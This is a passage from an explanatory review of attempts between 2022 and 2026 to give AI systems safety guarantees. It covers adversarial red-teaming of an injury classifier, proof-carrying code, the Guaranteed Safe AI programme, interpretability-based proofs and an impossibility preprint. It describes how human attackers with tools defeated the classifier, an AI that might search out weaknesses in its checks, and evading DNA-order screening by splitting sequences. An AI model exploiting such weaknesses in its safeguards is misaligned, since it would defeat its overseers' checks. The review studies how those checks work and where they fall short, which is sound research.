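The property is also very narrow. A change of 0.002 in a word's internal representation is probably too small to turn it into another word, so a certificate of this kind may cover only the original text. To prove that a model never gives instructions for a weapon, a developer would need a guarantee about the model's complete answers to any text a user might type.

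## 2022 to 2026: renewed calls for guarantees in AI safety

Unlike image classifiers, language models had no standard property to verify, and the harms that worry AI risk researchers are much harder to define than a change of label. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, therefore tested what could be achieved without proofs. Christiano, who had listed adversarial training alongside verification in 2018, proposed the project.

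### Searching for failures by hand

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a harmless task as a stand-in for one where failure would be catastrophic. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters continued fan-fiction stories by one sentence, and a classifier with 304 million parameters had to reject any continuation that introduced a physical injury. Attackers could write any text, so there was no small neighbourhood of inputs to verify, and only people could judge what counted as an injury.

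The group first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled passages and then attacked it in three rounds. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted, and another language model, GPT-3, paraphrased them. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the classifier's injury score. The three rounds added 18,910 training examples. Contractors then needed about twice as long to find a new failure:

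| Average time to find a failure | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

This is a modest gain for a method meant to prevent even a single failure, since a contractor with the tool could still defeat the final classifier in under half an hour. The contractors' later examples were less blatant, and one only implied that a character's father had died. But when the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, they found passages with direct injuries, so the contractors had not found all the obvious failures.

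Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary passages. In a test set of 100,033 passages with 2,447 injuries, the original and final classifiers each missed two injuries. They missed so few because the threshold was very strict, which also led them to reject about a quarter of the harmless passages. At this rate, a filter checking 100 million passages would still miss about 2,000 injuries, and with only two observed misses, the true rate could easily be three times as high.

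Ziegler and colleagues cited Wong and Kolter's work on certified defences and suggested that a semidefinite relaxation like the one Raghunathan's group had developed might provide a bound on reliability. Such a bound would need a mathematical description of the texts it covers and of what counts as an injury in them, and the project had neither.

### Replacing the network with verified code

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that testing could never be enough against an AI that might search for weaknesses itself. They wanted powerful AI to run only as proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s in which each program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program.

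A proof can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check. A checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the program and the proof, because the checker would reject a faulty proof. People would only have to trust the specification, the checker and the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to extend the same check to processors, drones and DNA synthesisers, which would not operate without a valid proof.

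They expected the deployed programs to generally be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings looked "far too messy" to verify. Networks would do the learning, and AI would then turn what they had learned into code. The AI might write this code directly or extract it from the weights using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its output.

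This proposal avoids the problem that Reluplex and its successors were built to solve, and the paper discusses none of these tools. It depends instead on converting the network into code that is easier to verify. A program that simply writes out the network's multiplications and ReLUs is no easier to verify than the network, so the conversion helps only if it finds a simpler structure. A network that recognises photographs may not have one. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worried that an AI might need human-level general intelligence before it could put its own knowledge into code.

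They also argued that proof was the only safe path. Gödel's completeness theorem states that anything true in every model of a theory has a proof. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI might find it. The argument is correct, but it puts no limit on the length of the proof. One can prove a true property of a finite machine by checking every state, but a kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states. As with ReLU networks, a true property may have no proof short enough to use.

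### World model, specification and verifier

In May 2024, a larger group set out a more general programme. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, included Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro, but also Clark Barrett, who had helped develop Reluplex, and Christian Szegedy, whose work on adversarial examples had revived interest in verification. Their proposal has three parts, which the collision-avoidance work illustrates:

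| Part | What it provides | Aircraft example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings | the equations of motion for both aircraft |
| Specification | the effects that are acceptable | no collision |
| Verifier | a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure | Bak and Tran's backward search |

The verifiers of 2016 and 2017 contribute to the third part. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, one can only verify how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. The ten ACAS Xu properties describe only this relation, so the networks could satisfy some of them and still cause collisions.

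Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part. Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9. Formal proof is the case where that bound is zero, so Reluplex would be at level 9, setting aside its rounding errors. The specifications that the early tools checked rank lower on their own scale, which runs from 0 to 7. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as those for ACAS Xu, are at level 3, while a level 7 specification would encode everything people might want in every context.

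Under the programme, a verifier could check each output before anyone acts on it, instead of proving something about the network. In the aircraft case, a program could compare each advisory with the safe conditions that Jeannin and colleagues had derived and switch to a backup controller if the advisory failed. The difficulty of the check would then depend on how complicated the aircraft's motion is, not on the size of the network. But the backup has to be safe at the moment of the switch. Dalrymple and colleagues note that one cannot simply turn off a moving car's controller.

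Network verifiers become relevant again if the specification or the world model contains trained networks. The proposal allows this because some human concepts are hard to define by hand. A proof is then only as good as the learned specification, a problem that Leike and colleagues recognised in 2018.

A proof also depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this bound is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. A system that runs for months would need an extremely accurate model or frequent new checks, and the group suggests approving systems for limited periods.

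### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Mechanistic interpretability also offers a way to verify a network without replacing it. The verifiers of 2017 used a network's weights but no explanation of why the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues tried to use such an explanation to shorten a proof.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" (2024) studied small transformers with a single attention layer, trained to output the largest of K numbers. One can prove a model's accuracy by running it on every possible list, but there are already about 16.8 million lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, and each extra number multiplies the total by 64. If the attention layer picks out the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof can treat these two steps separately. It bounds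 how much attention smaller numbers can attract and how reliably the copying works, then derives a lower bound on accuracy without running the model on every list.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method in which a program computes a worst-case bound on performance from the weights and the explanation. The proof is valid even if the explanation is wrong. But a poor explanation gives a weak bound or a long computation, so the bound and the computation time also measure how good the explanation is.

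Gross and colleagues found that more understanding led to more efficient proofs, though they called this evidence preliminary. They could not significantly shorten the part of the proof for the copying step. The main obstacle was that the weights contain many small, unexplained irregularities. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each, and the resulting errors accumulate, much as interval bounds become looser from layer to layer. One remedy they suggest is to estimate typical errors instead of worst-case ones, but the result would no longer be a proof.

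A lower bound on accuracy, unlike a Reluplex proof, only limits how often the model fails over a given set of inputs. A model with a proved accuracy of 99.9% could still give one catastrophic answer in a thousand.

### Proofs about software and events in the world

In 2024, critics of the new proposals objected that a proof applies to a mathematical description, which may differ from the real world. They cited the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had formally verified properties of the onboard software. The proof did not cover the atmosphere, the parachute or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes around a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only to about 40%.

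The critics thought that AI threats would be even harder to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting what an unknown virus does in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A model would also need accurate data about the starting state. Even with a perfect proof about a machine, someone would have to keep inspecting the physical machine to check that it matched the one in the proof.

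One reply was that the critics had attacked a more ambitious claim than that of Dalrymple and colleagues, whose short-term examples include DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens and computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials. A rule such as "reject every order that contains a long match with a listed genome" concerns strings of letters, so one can verify a program against it without simulating a body.

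This is a good answer for known pathogens, but the rule would miss a new one, and a customer might evade it by ordering a listed genome in short pieces. The properties that are easy to specify cover only part of the danger. Dalrymple and colleagues also proposed a more ambitious system that would keep the risk from any sequence below a set bound, and the objection applies in full to that system. They acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

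Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the general objection. They wrote that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argued that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This last argument is weaker, because the AI only has to predict the course of one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every harmful plan the AI might choose.

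Because human behaviour is hard to predict, the group suggests modelling people with a set of possible actions and requiring safety for all of them. This is sound, but it can make useful properties impossible to prove. For instance, if a faster intruder may turn in any direction, no controller can guarantee that the ownship escapes, so the modeller has to exclude some of the intruder's behaviour, as Bak and Tran did.

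### An impossibility claim

Agarwal's preprint *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026) uses two theorems to argue that no procedure can certify AI systems over unlimited inputs while being sound, complete and fast. A complete procedure certifies every aligned system, and a fast one runs in polynomial time.

Agarwal's argument about ReLU networks rests on the NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues. For systems that can simulate any computer program, the argument rests on Rice's theorem, which makes verification undecidable. Agarwal concedes that this second part does not apply to deployed language models, which have fixed context windows and finite precision.

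Like the earlier result, this one limits only verifiers that must handle every network. A developer needs just one useful system that a verifier can certify, and could train it to be certifiable, as Wong and Kolter did. The certificate would still be valid even if the verifier rejected other safe systems.

The second theorem has a more basic problem, because its argument holds for testing but verifiers can also read the weights. Agarwal argues that a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and that two systems can agree on all of these while only one is aligned.

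The preprint illustrates the difference with a classifier that has one parameter, θ. The classifier outputs 1 whenever its input is above θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a tester who tries no such input cannot distinguish them. A verifier that reads θ can verify alignment by comparing it with 0.05, and this check is sound, complete and fast.

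For the same reason, the two barriers are not independent, contrary to Agarwal's claim. Agarwal writes in the preprint that the second would remain even if every problem in NP could be solved quickly. But a fast, sound and complete verifier would then exist for the linear specifications that Katz and colleagues studied, even though these cover infinitely many real-valued inputs.

Agarwal also ran an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs. The specification required an output of at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. Interval bounds proved this for smaller squares covering up to 49% of the area but were inconclusive from 64% upwards. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the second theorem. But interval bounds are computed from the weights, not by testing individual inputs, so the theorem does not explain why they failed on larger squares. Either the bounds are too loose or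 the specification is false there, and a complete verifier could determine which. With two inputs, 32 ReLUs divide the plane into at most 529 regions, so the verifier would need to solve at most 529 small linear programs.

Agarwal notes that the preprint does not rule out proofs about bounded sets of inputs, and names Reluplex, Marabou and α,β-CROWN as tools for producing them. Verification over a bounded set is still hard in the worst case, because the NP-completeness proof uses inputs between 0 and 1.

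Agarwal's practical advice still holds despite these problems. A safety claim should state which inputs and specification it covers, and whether the method is sound. Agarwal also observes that ensuring the chosen set contains the inputs a system will receive in use may be harder than carrying out the proof. For a language model, the set of possible inputs is finite but enormous. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, and a proof would need a useful way to describe the dangerous ones.

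### Claims of neglect

Dalrymple and colleagues called their strategy "both promising and underexplored" and wanted it to receive far more money and attention. This judgement is significant because the group included people from both AI risk research and formal verification, but it applies to the strategy's three parts combined. They described the literature on verifying AI systems as large and referred readers to a 2021 textbook and a 2022 article by Seshia and colleagues. They cited neither Reluplex nor any other verifier paper from 2016 or 2017, though they almost certainly knew the work, since one of Reluplex's developers was in the group.

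Tegmark and Omohundro saw deploying something other than a neural network as a neglected option, so more work on ReLU verifiers would not have addressed their main concern. They thought some younger researchers had come to equate AI with neural networks. They also cited an estimate that the world would spend less than $150 million on AI safety research in 2023.
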